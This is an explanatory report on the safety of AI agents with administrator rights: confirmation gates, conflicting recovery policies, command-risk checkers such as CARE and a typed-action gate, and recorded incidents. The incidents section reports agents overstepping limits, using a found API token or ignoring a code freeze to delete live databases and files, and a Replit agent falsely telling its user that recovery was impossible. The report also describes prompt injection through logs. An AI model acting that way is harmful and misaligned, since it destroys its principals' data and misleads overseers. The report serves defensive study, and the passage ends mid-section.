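# Safety of AI agents that run administrative commands: confirmation gates, policy conflicts and cascading recovery actions

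## What an administrative agent does and how a command can harm a system

An administrative agent is a language model that issues commands able to change an operating system or the services on it, with full or nearly full administrator rights. Such agents do the work of system administrators and on-call engineers, such as restarting programs that have stopped responding, freeing disk space, changing configuration files and moving a database's traffic to a spare server. Engineers call the use of AI for this work AIOps (AI for IT operations). Many of these jobs are recovery actions, which are meant to restore a failing system. Recorded incidents show that the commands that repair a system can also take it down.

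Agents vary in how much authority they hold. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveyed research up to August 2026 and found 13 operational systems that researchers or companies had evaluated. Eight of them only read data and gave advice. Five drafted changes or carried them out within set limits. The survey covers published work, so it misses agents that companies run but never describe in print.

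### The loop, the shell and root rights

An alert usually starts the agent's work. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, describe the common cycle, in which the agent responds to the alert by querying logs and measurements over several rounds, then passes its finding to a person or to another agent that applies the repair. At the level of single commands, the agent repeats four steps: observe, propose a command, run it, and read the output.

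The model only produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, feeds it data and carries out what it proposes. For example, when a server's disk is almost full, the harness passes the alert to the model, which responds with a command that lists the size of each directory. The harness runs the command and adds the output to the model's input. After a few more rounds of inspection, the model proposes a command that deletes files. A simple harness treats the deletion the same way as the listing, as a string of text to run.

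That string goes to a shell, the program through which administrators give commands to a Linux or Unix system. A shell is both a command interpreter and a programming language, according to GNU's *What is a shell?*, and it can execute commands from a string with nobody at the keyboard. Before running the text, it replaces variables and symbols with their current values, so the same command can have different effects. For example, `rm -r /backup/$OLD` deletes one old backup if the variable `OLD` holds that backup's name, but deletes the whole backup directory if `OLD` is empty.

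Many of an administrator's commands involve services, the long-running programs, such as databases and web servers, that other programs depend on. On systems that use the service manager systemd, administrators control services with `systemctl`. A single `systemctl` command can stop a database for every application connected to it.

What a command may do depends on the account that runs it. On Linux, the administrator's account is root, and processes with root's rights "bypass all kernel permission checks", according to the Linux manual page *capabilities(7)*. The kernel is the core of the operating system. Agents generally inherit the rights of whoever starts them. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of agent source code, found that locally installed agents run with the full privileges of the user who launches them, and that every stage inside the agent has those same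 privileges.

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looked for counterparts to 116 mechanisms from standard operating-system textbooks in current agents. It found 65 missing, most of them protections. An agent passes everything it receives, from the user's instructions to the text of a file it opens, to a single model that does not keep instructions separate from data. The commands the model produces run with all the user's rights. The paper's experiments covered coding agents on developers' machines, where the user need not be root. When root starts an agent with this design, any command the model produces can affect the whole machine.

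A desktop computer moves a deleted document to a recycle bin, but a shell command that deletes a file makes the kernel remove the file's name immediately. Once the last name is gone and no process has the file open, the kernel frees the space for reuse, according to the Linux manual page *unlink(2)*, and other programs may soon write over it. The agent reads the command's output only after the deletion has happened.

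### Four sources of harm

The failures described below can occur even when the model has no intent to do damage. *Agentao* (2026), a design for software that runs agents under policies, treats the model as an unreliable decision-maker that may misunderstand a policy, choose an unsafe action or be manipulated by hostile text. The same assumption is useful here.

The agent may misdiagnose a failure and repair something that was not broken. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 90 recorded failures of microservice systems, which are applications built from many small programs that call one another, and scored whether the first component each model named was the root cause. The most accurate run, with GPT-6.1 Sol writing its own analysis code, was right in 88.9% of cases. GPT-6 Astra reached 86.7%, and three cheaper models averaged between 65% and 77%,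 depending on the harness. The budget did not cover the strongest models of the time, such as Claude Fable, so the best agents may well do better. But the test excluded cases with several faults at once and cases whose data held no trace of the fault, and real incidents include both.

One of the 90 shows how the error happens. A fault had made an online shop's inventory service unreachable. The inventory service logged no errors because no requests reached it, while the shopping-cart service that depended on it logged hundreds of refused connections. Two agents with built-in investigation procedures identified the cart service as the cause. An agent that acted on that answer would have restarted a working service and left the fault in place. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a test based on written incident reports, points to a similar pattern. Root causes in its reports often have the form "A due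 to B", and models tend to repeat A, which the incident summary already mentions, and miss B.

The answer can also change from one run to the next. Bi and colleagues ran each case three times and found that the small model GPT-6 Luna got about a third of the cases right in some runs and wrong in others. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the share was 7 or 8%.

An appropriate action can also cause harm if it is applied to the wrong target. For example, deleting old logs is a common fix for a full disk, but some files that look like old logs are essential. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, records every change to its files in a write-ahead log, which it needs to recover after a crash. Until version 10, it kept this log in a directory named `pg_xlog`. Users sometimes mistook the contents for inessential log files and deleted them, "causing irrecoverable data loss", as the developers wrote in PostgreSQL's *Release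 Notes*. They renamed the directory `pg_wal` to discourage the error. An agent that judges files by their names could make the same mistake. Li and colleagues found a less visible case in coding agents, where a task number referred to a wrapper around a process instead of the process itself, so the agent could report the task as stopped while the process was still running.

Attackers can also influence an agent through the text it reads. Logs, error messages and tickets contain words that outsiders wrote. A server that fails on a malformed request often records part of it, so anyone who can send such a request may be able to insert text that the agent will read. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that adversaries can therefore write to the telemetry (logs, measurements and request traces) that infrastructure agents use as input. Pasquini and colleagues showed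 that an attacker with no access to a system and no prior knowledge of how it works can use this method to steer an agent's choice of repair.

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) measured how often AI models follow instructions planted in the material they read. Eight models acted as cloud debugging assistants and read logs and error reports containing 32 different planted instructions, some disguised as references to company repair procedures. The test software intercepted every command, so nothing ran. When the prompt allowed the models to investigate and fix problems, the share of trials in which they issued the planted command word for word ranged from 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 86.2% (Llama 3.3 70B). Sonnet still issued some other dangerous command in 19.4% of trials.

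These models are behind the best of late 2026, and their rates will become outdated, but a second result from the same test seems more likely to last. On logs that contained no attack, Llama issued dangerous commands in 44% of trials and Claude Opus 4.6 in 18%. Some of those logs were reports of resolved incidents that listed the repair steps already taken. Shah attributes this to differences in whether models treat operational text as information or as instructions, and an agent that runs every command it reads in a log is dangerous even without an attacker.

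Finally, a correct command aimed at the right machine can still do damage because of what else is happening there. Moving a database's work to its spare server is routine. The tool repmgr, which manages such pairs, refuses to switch during certain kinds of backup. Administrators who follow its guide, *preparing for switchover*, also check first that the copy is not lagging and that applications are quiet. In a 2019 ClusterLabs mailing-list thread, *PostgreSQL PAF failover issue*, an administrator described a planned switch that went wrong. The database had not finished writing its changes to disk and needed more than 60 seconds to stop. The time limit expired, and the cluster software fenced the server, forcibly shutting it out of the group. With less unwritten data, the same command would probably have succeeded.

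### Why removing root rights is only a partial answer

Taking away root access is a good safeguard for an agent that only diagnoses problems. If an agent can only read logs and describe resources, Shah notes, nobody can use it to seize privileges or run hostile code, whatever the logs contain. But such an agent cannot repair anything. Restarting a system service normally takes administrator rights, which is why administrators who follow repmgr's guide run `systemctl` through `sudo`, a program that runs a single command with root's rights.

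Since version 2.2, the Linux kernel has divided root's power into units called capabilities, which administrators can grant one at a time. One capability permits rebooting, and another permits changing the system clock. But the division is uneven. `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` covers mounting disks, setting storage quotas and dozens of other operations, and so many programs need it that the Linux manual page describes it as "the new root". An agent that holds it still has most of root's power.

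An agent can do some of the worst damage without root access. PostgreSQL runs under an ordinary account that owns the database's files, and the job that copies its logs to the backup store runs under the same account. An agent confined to that account could still delete the write-ahead log, because the operating system allows the account to remove its own files. Restricting one tool's rights may not help either. Li and colleagues found that when a coding agent's file tool refused a write, the same write succeeded through the shell.

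### The worked example: db1 and db2

For example, an administrative agent might maintain two PostgreSQL servers, db1 and db2, with root rights on both. Applications read and write the live database on db1. Server db2 holds a copy and applies db1's changes as they arrive, sometimes with a short delay.

The archive job on db1, which copies each finished write-ahead log file to a separate backup store, has been failing for nine days. According to PostgreSQL's *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)*, PostgreSQL removes or reuses a log file only after the archive job reports success. Until then, it keeps the file and retries, while new files, normally 16 megabytes each, accumulate. The disk on db1 is now 97% full, mostly with log files that have not been backed up.

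If the disk fills, the database will shut down. The shutdown loses no committed transactions, but the database stays offline until someone frees space. The backups also depend on the unarchived logs, because an administrator who restores a backup can bring it up to date only by replaying an unbroken sequence of log files from the start of that backup.

In *Postgres is Out of Disk and How to Recover*, Christensen lists a failing archive job among the common causes of a full disk and says administrators often react by deleting the logs, which corrupts the database. Once the archive job works again, PostgreSQL removes the surplus logs by itself.

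Three policies apply to the pair. A policy is a machine-readable rule that permits, forbids or requires an action under stated conditions.

- Policy A: if the live database is silent for 30 seconds, switch to the other server and shut the old one out.
- Policy B: if a disk passes 95%, delete files older than seven days and restart the database.
- Policy C: never delete a log file that the archive does not yet hold.

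Each policy is reasonable on its own, and three different teams could have written them. Patroni, a program that manages groups of PostgreSQL servers, waits thirty seconds by default before an automatic switch, according to its *Dynamic Configuration Settings*. Policy A shuts the old server out because it might otherwise restart and still act as the live server. Both servers would then accept changes, which leads to "confusion and ultimately data loss", according to PostgreSQL's *Failover*. Policy B is routine housekeeping, and Policy C protects the backups.

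### The order of defences

*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) proposes treating a model's output as a proposal, never as a command. Separate software with fixed rules checks each proposal, runs it with as few rights as possible and records the outcome. This separation is needed because an instruction in the prompt, such as "do not delete backups", is only more text influencing the model's output. Li and colleagues found that prompt rules met none of the classic criteria for a security monitor, which require that nobody can bypass it or tamper with it and that others can verify its correctness.

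A command proposed by an administrative agent passes through a series of defences before it takes effect. The first assesses what the command would change and how bad and lasting the result could be. A risky command then goes to a confirmation gate, a component outside the model that allows the action, refuses it or holds it until someone approves. Policies apply next, and a combining rule turns their verdicts into a single decision when they disagree.

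An action that passes the checks still runs under limits. The agent may have to choose a typed action, an operation from a fixed list with named targets, instead of writing free shell text. A sandbox enforced by the operating system restricts what the process can read, write or reach. An estimate of the action's blast radius, meaning the services, machines or data it can affect, may be used to keep that radius small. Other limits guard against cascades, in which one recovery action triggers the next. If the action still causes harm, rollback returns the system to an earlier recorded state, where one exists.

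Formal checks belong before any of this, and before an incident occurs. Engineers run them on a mathematical description of the recovery rules to learn, for instance, whether Policies A, B and C can ever conflict. There is little evidence for the path as a whole. None of the 13 systems in the survey by Bilal and colleagues had been tested on the complete chain of proposal, independent check, execution and rollback.

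## Recorded incidents of agents damaging systems

Most public evidence of agents damaging live systems comes from the people and companies affected, often within days of the event. The six cases below date from July 2025 to October 2026. Agents took part in five. In the sixth, the loss of an edited television series, the broadcaster denies that AI was involved. Most of the agents were coding assistants that developers were using to write or repair software. They are included because they had access to live systems and ran commands that changed them.

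### Access wider than the task

On 24 April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental businesses. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system where developers test changes. When it hit a credential mismatch, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.

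To do this, the agent needed an API token, a string of characters that authorises a program's requests to a service. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, and wrote that he had no idea it could also delete storage. The agent sent Railway one request, which called `volumeDelete` on a volume that held live data. Railway required no confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

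In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirmed that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Crane wrote that Railway offered no tokens with narrower access. According to Abdelwahab, Railway did offer tokens limited to one project, but the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious.

Railway stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, so they disappeared too. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping to rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. Abdelwahab wrote that Railway eventually recovered all of it, and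 *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) put the recovery two days after the loss.

Users had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through Railway's web dashboard, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, and a Railway employee explained in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that deletion through the API was permanent. Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API only after the PocketOS incident, as it announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026).

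Excess access is also Amazon's explanation for a December 2025 outage involving Kiro, its coding agent. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a February 2026 Financial Times report on the case. According to this summary, engineers at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, let AI tools make changes without oversight, and Kiro caused a 13-hour outage by choosing to delete and rebuild a system. The tools reportedly had the permissions of a human operator, and no second person had to review their changes.

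The outage affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and argued that the same misconfigured role could have caused trouble with any developer tool or with manual work. *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reports that Amazon also told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation by default but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

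Amazon's statement explains why the action could succeed but does not mention the reported decision to delete and rebuild. The Stack, citing the Financial Times, quotes an unnamed senior employee as saying that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention". The employee said there had been two such outages, but Amazon called the claim of a second one "entirely false". Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The larger AWS outage of October 2025 was separate and involved no language model. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* notes that Amazon blamed that outage on a bug in its automation software.

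### Live data treated as disposable

In two cases from 2026, an agent destroyed live data while working with what should have been a disposable copy. In July, a developer was using Claude Opus 5 to rework the comparison pages of a personal website. According to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), the developer connected the agent directly to the site's live database and let it run commands and correct the database's structure on its own.

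The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages changes to a database's structure and records them in migration files. It ran `prisma migrate diff`, which can use a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that Prisma empties and rebuilds from the migrations. The agent gave the live database's address as the shadow's, so Prisma emptied the live database and began rebuilding it from an outdated set of migrations.

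The incident took about ten minutes and affected all 22 tables, including users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared completely because the old migrations did not include them. The developer restored part of the data from backups and other sources, but had to rebuild the site and refill its database. The command's name suggests a harmless comparison, but a single argument made it dangerous.

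The September case involved Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on a Windows computer. The developer was repairing software that analyses historical stock options data, and had told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that ten of eleven jobs went well. The last job was to rebuild the mirror, a test copy of the project.

An existing script could not refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote and ran its own script to delete the old copy first. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but point elsewhere on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and deleted files there. Antipov (2026) reported in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* that the script's log recorded 55,550 deleted files. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the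 old mirror, and the developer identified the other 48,218 as live project files. The deletion took 103 seconds.

It also damaged the project's local history, which the version-control program Git keeps in a folder inside the project. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents. The developer had no current copy on a remote server. A sandbox might have confined the script to the mirror, but Claude Code's built-in sandbox does not work on Windows without an added Linux layer, Antipov notes.

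### A freeze that existed only as an instruction

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application on Replit, a platform where an AI agent writes and runs software for its users. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he had worked with the agent for nine days on a front end for a database of business contacts. He then told the agent to freeze the code.

The agent deleted the live database anyway, including data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported. Lemkin had also told the agent to show all proposed changes before making them, according to SFist (2025). Both safeguards were written instructions to the model, and no separate software seems to have enforced them. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data, and said this "should never be possible".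 He promised to separate development databases from live ones.

The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but Vanlightly recounts that he tried one anyway and got the data back. The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes.

### The disputed television edit

In October 2026, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed the second series of *The Challenge Sverige* until 2027 because the finished edit was gone. Unnamed sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company had given an AI agent access to the server holding the edit and that the agent had deleted the whole project. That first report, summarised in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026), put the loss at many hundreds of days of work. At that point TV4 confirmed only a technical breakdown and said it knew nothing about AI being involved.

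*No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4 then investigated and concluded that a person had deleted the series and that AI played no part. A backup had also failed, but the raw footage survived, so the editors could start again. Nobody has published a command, a log or the name of an agent. The claim that AI deleted the series rests only on anonymous sources, and the broadcaster's own investigation contradicts it, so the case should not count as an agent incident unless better evidence appears.

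### Safeguards in the six cases

| Case | Was there a confirmation gate? | Had someone switched it off? | Was access wider than the task? | Did the same access reach the backups? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | No, only instructions to the agent | No gate to switch off | Yes, a development agent could change live data | No, rollback still worked |
| Kiro, December 2025 | Yes, Kiro asks for authorisation by default | Unclear; engineers reportedly let it act alone | Yes, according to Amazon | Unknown |
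| PocketOS, April 2026 | None in Railway's API; Cursor offers approvals | Unknown for Cursor | Yes, a token made for web domains could delete storage | Yes for backups in the volume, but Railway recovered the data |
| Live database used as shadow, July 2026 | No manual confirmation | The developer let the agent run commands alone | Yes, it could rebuild the live database | Not entirely; backups restored part of the data |
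| Claude Code files, September 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, the script could delete the originals | Yes for the local Git history |
| Television edit, October 2026 (AI role disputed) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; the backup failed |

In all five cases involving an agent, the agent had access to more than its task required. None of the accounts describes a person approving the damaging command itself. How much the owners recovered depended largely on whether there was a copy the command could not reach.

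The same weakness could affect db1 and db2. An agent with root access on db1 can read the archive job's credentials for the backup store. If those credentials also allow deletion, one mistaken cleanup could remove both the logs on db1 and the backups.

### What incident reports cannot show

Nobody knows how often agents do this kind of damage, because nobody counts the runs in which nothing goes wrong. The developer in the September case, for example, mentioned ten successful jobs only because the eleventh went wrong. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, lists 188 cases in which agents caused harm without an attacker, but even a perfect list of failures would not give a failure rate. Cyera sells protection against such failures, and its list is more useful as a guide to original accounts than as a measurement.

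Published cases are also an uneven sample. A founder who has lost a database has good reason to write about it publicly, while a large company may prefer to handle an outage quietly. The Kiro case became widely known because employees spoke to a newspaper. Many more incidents have probably gone unpublished, and the published ones may be unusually dramatic.

Many accounts rest on a single person's word. The July and September 2026 cases both come from Reddit posts, and the September post is no longer online. Antipov found no independent confirmation of how many files the developer lost. A Railway customer wrote in the support thread *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent* that Railway's built-in agent, when asked to analyse a connection error, deleted the database and its disk and set up an empty replacement. Abdelwahab writes that this agent holds all destructive operations for the user's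 review. The customer may have approved the change without noticing, the review may have failed, or the customer may be mistaken. The thread contains no reply from Railway that settles the question.

The companies describing these incidents have interests to protect. Amazon sells Kiro, Abdelwahab's article on the PocketOS deletion also promotes Railway's tools for agents, and Crane had contacted lawyers by the time he published. Their statements are most convincing where opposing sides agree, as Crane and Abdelwahab do about the token, or where they admit something embarrassing, such as Amazon's misconfigured role.

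Published accounts of an incident can keep early claims that were later corrected. The entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), lists "significant data loss" in a summary marked as AI-generated, though Railway later recovered the data. Prada (2026) blamed an agent for the Swedish loss in the body of *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season*, although the article's subheading gave TV4's explanation of human error.

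An agent's own explanation is the weakest evidence of cause, although it often attracts the most attention. When Crane asked the Cursor agent why it had deleted the volume, it produced what he called a confession, listing the safety rules it had broken and stating that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That explanation fits the events, but a language model writes it afterwards, as a plausible continuation of a conversation that now includes the rules, the failure and a request to account for it. The model can repeat facts from the session correctly and still give the wrong reason for the command.

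The Replit case shows how unreliable these statements can be. The agent wrote that it had "panicked", and it wrongly told Lemkin that his data could not be recovered. Records made during the event are better evidence. Crane and Railway both published the `volumeDelete` request, which shows what the agent asked for and that Railway's system accepted it, whatever the model's reasons were.

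## Judging a command before it runs

### Why a list of forbidden words fails

The simplest check searches the text of a proposed command for forbidden words or patterns, such as `rm -rf /`, an instruction to delete everything on the machine. It works poorly because the shell rewrites a command before running it. *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, by Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues, describes a well-known 2015 bug in the Linux updater for the games shop Steam. The update script looked up its own folder, saved the result in the variable `STEAMROOT`, and more than 340 lines later ran `rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*` to empty that folder. If a user started the script from inside the folder, the lookup could fail and leave the variable empty. The shell then turned the command into `rm -rf /*`, which appeared nowhere in the script, and deleted every file the user had permission to delete.

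Lazarek and colleagues also measured how well pattern matching finds such errors. ShellCheck, the standard tool for checking shell scripts, looks for suspicious patterns in the text. It gave a relevant warning for 42 of 116 known bugs in 61 real scripts. When the team reworded the scripts containing those 42 bugs without changing what they did, ShellCheck found none of the bugs. SaSh, which the team built to simulate a script's effects on files, found 115 of the original bugs and all 42 reworded ones, although it took up to a minute for some. It missed one bug, in a script that deleted a folder the user had named, which is often what the user wants.

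A small edit can reverse a script's effect. Lazarek, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again*, compare two attempted repairs of the Steam script that differ by one character. One empties the folder unless it is the root of the disk, and the other empties it only if it is the root. Both contain the same `rm` command, so checking for listed words does not distinguish them. *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (2019) warns that the shell can easily pass a command too many or too few arguments, and that the command's effects can be permanent.

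Word lists rarely stop harmless work. In *CARE*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a list of 22 patterns on 549 commands. The list refused none of the 329 harmless commands but caught only 17% of the 220 dangerous ones. It did better on published exploit code, where it beat the team's own method, because such code often contains standard destructive commands in plain form.

### How CARE scores a command

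CARE, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, examines one command at a time, just before the shell receives it. It has access to the command and a few facts about the file system, such as where links lead, but not to the user's request or the agent's reasoning. The check has five steps.

1. CARE rewrites the command in a standard form, without running any of it, so that different spellings of the same command look alike.
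2. It parses the result, working out which words are programs, which are arguments and where the output goes. The structure gets a score between 0 and 1. An ordinary pipe, which passes one program's output to another, scores 0.05, while sending text to an interpreter to run as code scores 1. If parsing fails and the text contains a high-risk word, CARE refuses the command.
3. It scores the command's meaning by looking up the program in a list of about 250. Programs that only read data score 0, those that copy or move files 0.15, network transfers 0.40 and destructive commands 1. A program missing from the list scores 0.35. Risky options raise the score.
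4. It scores each path the command names and keeps the highest result. Reading a file in `/etc`, where Linux keeps system settings, scores 0.10, and writing there scores 0.70.
5. It compares the command with 139 known risky patterns. Most come from public catalogues of attack techniques, and these count for more than the 16 patterns the team wrote itself.

CARE then adds up the four scores with fixed weights:

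total = 0.3 × meaning + 0.3 × paths + 0.3 × patterns + 0.1 × structure

It allows a command with a total below 0.15, denies one with a total of 0.35 or more, and issues a warning for anything in between. The team chose the weights and thresholds using 1,313 other commands. The total is a rough measure of risk, not the probability that a command is harmful.

For example, one harmless command in the paper uses the program `rsync` to copy a folder to another machine. It scores 0.40 for meaning, because it is a network transfer, and 0.75 for patterns, because it matches a rule about copying between machines. Its paths and structure score 0. The weighted total is 0.12 + 0.225 = 0.345, just inside the warning band.

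With these weights, even a maximum score for meaning, paths or patterns adds only 0.3, which is too little for a denial. CARE therefore also denies a command in the warning band outright if a single piece of evidence is strong enough, such as an attempt to write to a protected system path. A language model judges only the remaining commands. It receives the scores along with each command and is instructed to answer "dangerous" when uncertain.

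In the main test, 117 of the 549 commands fell in the warning band. CARE denied 94 of them outright and sent 23 to the model, Qwen3-Coder-30B. The model allowed three, all harmless copies between machines, and denied the other 20.

### What CARE catches and what it refuses

CARE caught 167 of the 220 dangerous commands (75.91%) and refused three of the 329 harmless ones (0.91%). Refusing a legitimate, safe action is called a false denial. The paper's headline figure is an F1 score of 85.64%, the harmonic mean of the share of dangerous commands caught and the share of alarms that were correct (167 of 170).

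To measure how much harm got past the check, the team also prompted Qwen3-Coder-30B with attack goals from RedCode, a collection of tests for coding agents, and ran the 600 resulting commands in an isolated environment. The "realised harm" in the table is the share of these commands that passed the check and then ran successfully.

| Check | Dangerous commands caught | Harmless commands refused | Realised harm | Average time |
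|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 74.83% | 0 ms |
| List of 22 patterns | 17.27% | 0% | 72.67% | 0.01 ms |
| Language model judging every command | 67.27% | 11.25% | 51.33% | 45.90 ms |
| Granite Guardian, IBM's safety model | 82.27% | 45.90% | 26.33% | 17.25 ms |
| CARE without its language model | 75.91% | 1.82% | 37.33% | 0.34 ms |
| Full CARE | 75.91% | 0.91% | 52.50% | 2.32 ms |

The version of CARE that denies every command in the warning band had the lowest harm figure, 37.33%. Adding the language model as a judge halved false denials in the main test but let through more of the RedCode-derived attacks. Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge was too lenient because the same model had written the commands. That model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, is also far weaker than the best models of late 2026, and a stronger judge might do better. For now, the choice between the two versions depends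 on whether a missed attack or a false denial would do more harm.

CARE caught 90.8% of 250 disguised dangerous commands, and the word list caught 39.2%. The 250 commands were variations on only 50 originals, so these rates are not directly comparable with those from the main test.

CARE's performance depends heavily on the lower threshold. In the version without the language model, reducing it from 0.15 to 0.10 raised the share of dangerous commands caught to 96.82%, but it also raised false denials from 1.82% to 23.10%. Programs missing from CARE's list probably explain much of that increase. Such a program scores 0.35 for meaning, which adds 0.105 to the total. If nothing else about the command looks risky, CARE flags it at the lower threshold but allows it at the default one, so unfamiliar programs usually run by default.

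CARE interfered little with ordinary work. On 300 harmless tasks with up to five attempts each, an agent completed 65.33% both with full CARE and with no check, but only 49.33% with Granite Guardian, which refused many harmless commands. These were everyday shell tasks, though, and an administrative agent's commands look more alarming. In further tests, the team excluded `sudo` commands from the harmless set, but administrators need `sudo` for much of their work.

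### What the error rates mean when danger is rare

Two-fifths of the commands in CARE's main test were dangerous. The share is probably far smaller in normal use, so a larger proportion of alarms would be false even if the check worked just as well.

Suppose an agent issues a million commands and one in 1,000 is dangerous. At the measured rates, CARE catches about 759 of the 1,000 dangerous commands and lets the other 241 run. It also refuses about 9,090 (0.91%) of the 999,000 harmless commands. About 12 of every 13 of its roughly 9,850 refusals are therefore false alarms.

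The general formula is:

share of alarms that are false = f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + rp]

Here p is the share of commands that are dangerous, r is the share of dangerous commands the check catches, and f is the share of harmless commands it refuses. Liu and colleagues give an example with p at 1%. Out of 10,000 commands, CARE then refuses 76 dangerous ones, misses 24 and refuses about 90 harmless ones, so slightly more than half of the commands it refuses are harmless.

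The false-denial rate affects this calculation most and is also its least certain figure. It is based on only three false denials in 329 commands, so the true rate for similar commands could plausibly be a third as high or nearly three times as high. In three further tests, full CARE refused between 8.13% and 13.04% of the harmless commands. At 8.13%, with the same detection rate and one dangerous command in 1,000, it would refuse more than 100 harmless commands for every dangerous one it refused.

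Nobody has a reliable figure for p. Shah's experiments with planted instructions suggest that p can be much higher for an agent reading misleading logs, since some models issued dangerous commands in a large share of trials. An owner could estimate p by recording an agent's proposed commands for several weeks, without running them, and having an administrator label a sample. Without such an estimate, an F1 score from a test with a very different mix of safe and dangerous commands is a poor guide to how many alarms will be real.

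### Judging the resolved action

A check can avoid some of the problems of shell text by working out what a command will do before judging it. *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026) tests a gate that never reads the text of a command. A separate component, the realiser, first turns the command into a typed action, which consists of a verb such as "delete", the files it would affect and the area of the disk, or zone, that each file belongs to. If the command names a program by its path, the typed action also includes a fingerprint of the program's contents, so renaming the program does not disguise it.

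The realiser expands variables and file patterns and follows links to their target files. If it cannot work out in advance what a command will do, it reports this, and the gate does not allow the command. An agent can also submit a typed action instead of shell text.

The gate applies seven rules to the action and returns "allow", "ask" or "deny". The factors the rules check include the zones of the files, the program's identity and the number of files affected. If the gate returns "ask", the action is held for approval, which is given as a single-use credential tied to that exact action.

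The gate gave the expected answer for all 61 cases in a fixed table, in both rounds of testing. Jing also ran 65 test scripts with and without the gate. Without it, 25 scripts made changes that the policy prohibited, compared with none when the gate was on. All eight harmless scripts still ran with the gate on.

The gate checks each statement separately and carries nothing over to the next. For example, if one statement changes where the shell looks for programs, the gate ignores that change when it checks a program name in the next statement. CARE also checks each command alone, so a series of steps that each look harmless can get past either one.

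The second limit is that the gate's rules cover only files. A command that stops a database may not name a file. The request that deleted PocketOS's volume at Railway took effect on another company's computers, where this gate could not have assessed it. As a sensible precaution, the gate normally sends an action with no file target for approval, but it cannot show the approver what the action would do. CARE might not flag such a request. If an agent sends it with `curl`, a common program for web requests, the published base score gives a total of 0.12, low enough for the command to run unless another rule raises the score.

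### Why 61 out of 61 says little by itself

A perfect score on a fixed table shows only that the gate agrees with that table. Jing wrote both the rules and the cases, so a situation Jing overlooked may be missing from both. Freezing the table prevents later changes to the answers, but it does not make the cases independent of the rules.

There are also only 61 cases. If they were a random sample of what agents propose, a gate that was wrong 4.8% of the time would still judge all 61 correctly about once in 20 attempts. Because the sample is not random, the error rate in real use could be even higher.

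Jing addressed part of this problem by using mutation testing to check the tests themselves. The tester deliberately introduces a defect into the rules and reruns the test cases. If no result changes, the cases would also miss that defect if someone introduced it by accident. Jing made 50 such changes, and the tests detected 46 (92%). This percentage measures how sensitive the tests are, not how often the gate is right.

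Three of the four undetected defects exposed gaps in the test cases. One concerned `su`, a command for switching to another user's account, which was missing from the list of privileged tools. The others concerned how the gate matches a path to a zone and how it treats a declared path that passes through a link. Whether the tests detected the fourth depended on which files were on the test machine, and deleting one file raised the score from 92% to 94%.

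Jing learned more from cases outside the table. Of 216 commands translated from an earlier Windows test, the gate allowed 30 for which the original answer was refusal. Jing had predicted none. Twenty of these came from the translation, for example where the harmful part was in a document that the translated command left out. The other ten came from a real difference in the rules, because the Windows test protected certain folders by name and the Linux gate protects zones. Jing also found an error that no earlier test had caught, in which a badly formed command could reach the gate with an empty list of targets, leaving the gate with nothing to refuse.

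### Policy B under both methods

To carry out the clean-up in Policy B, the agent on db1 might propose this command, which deletes log files older than seven days:

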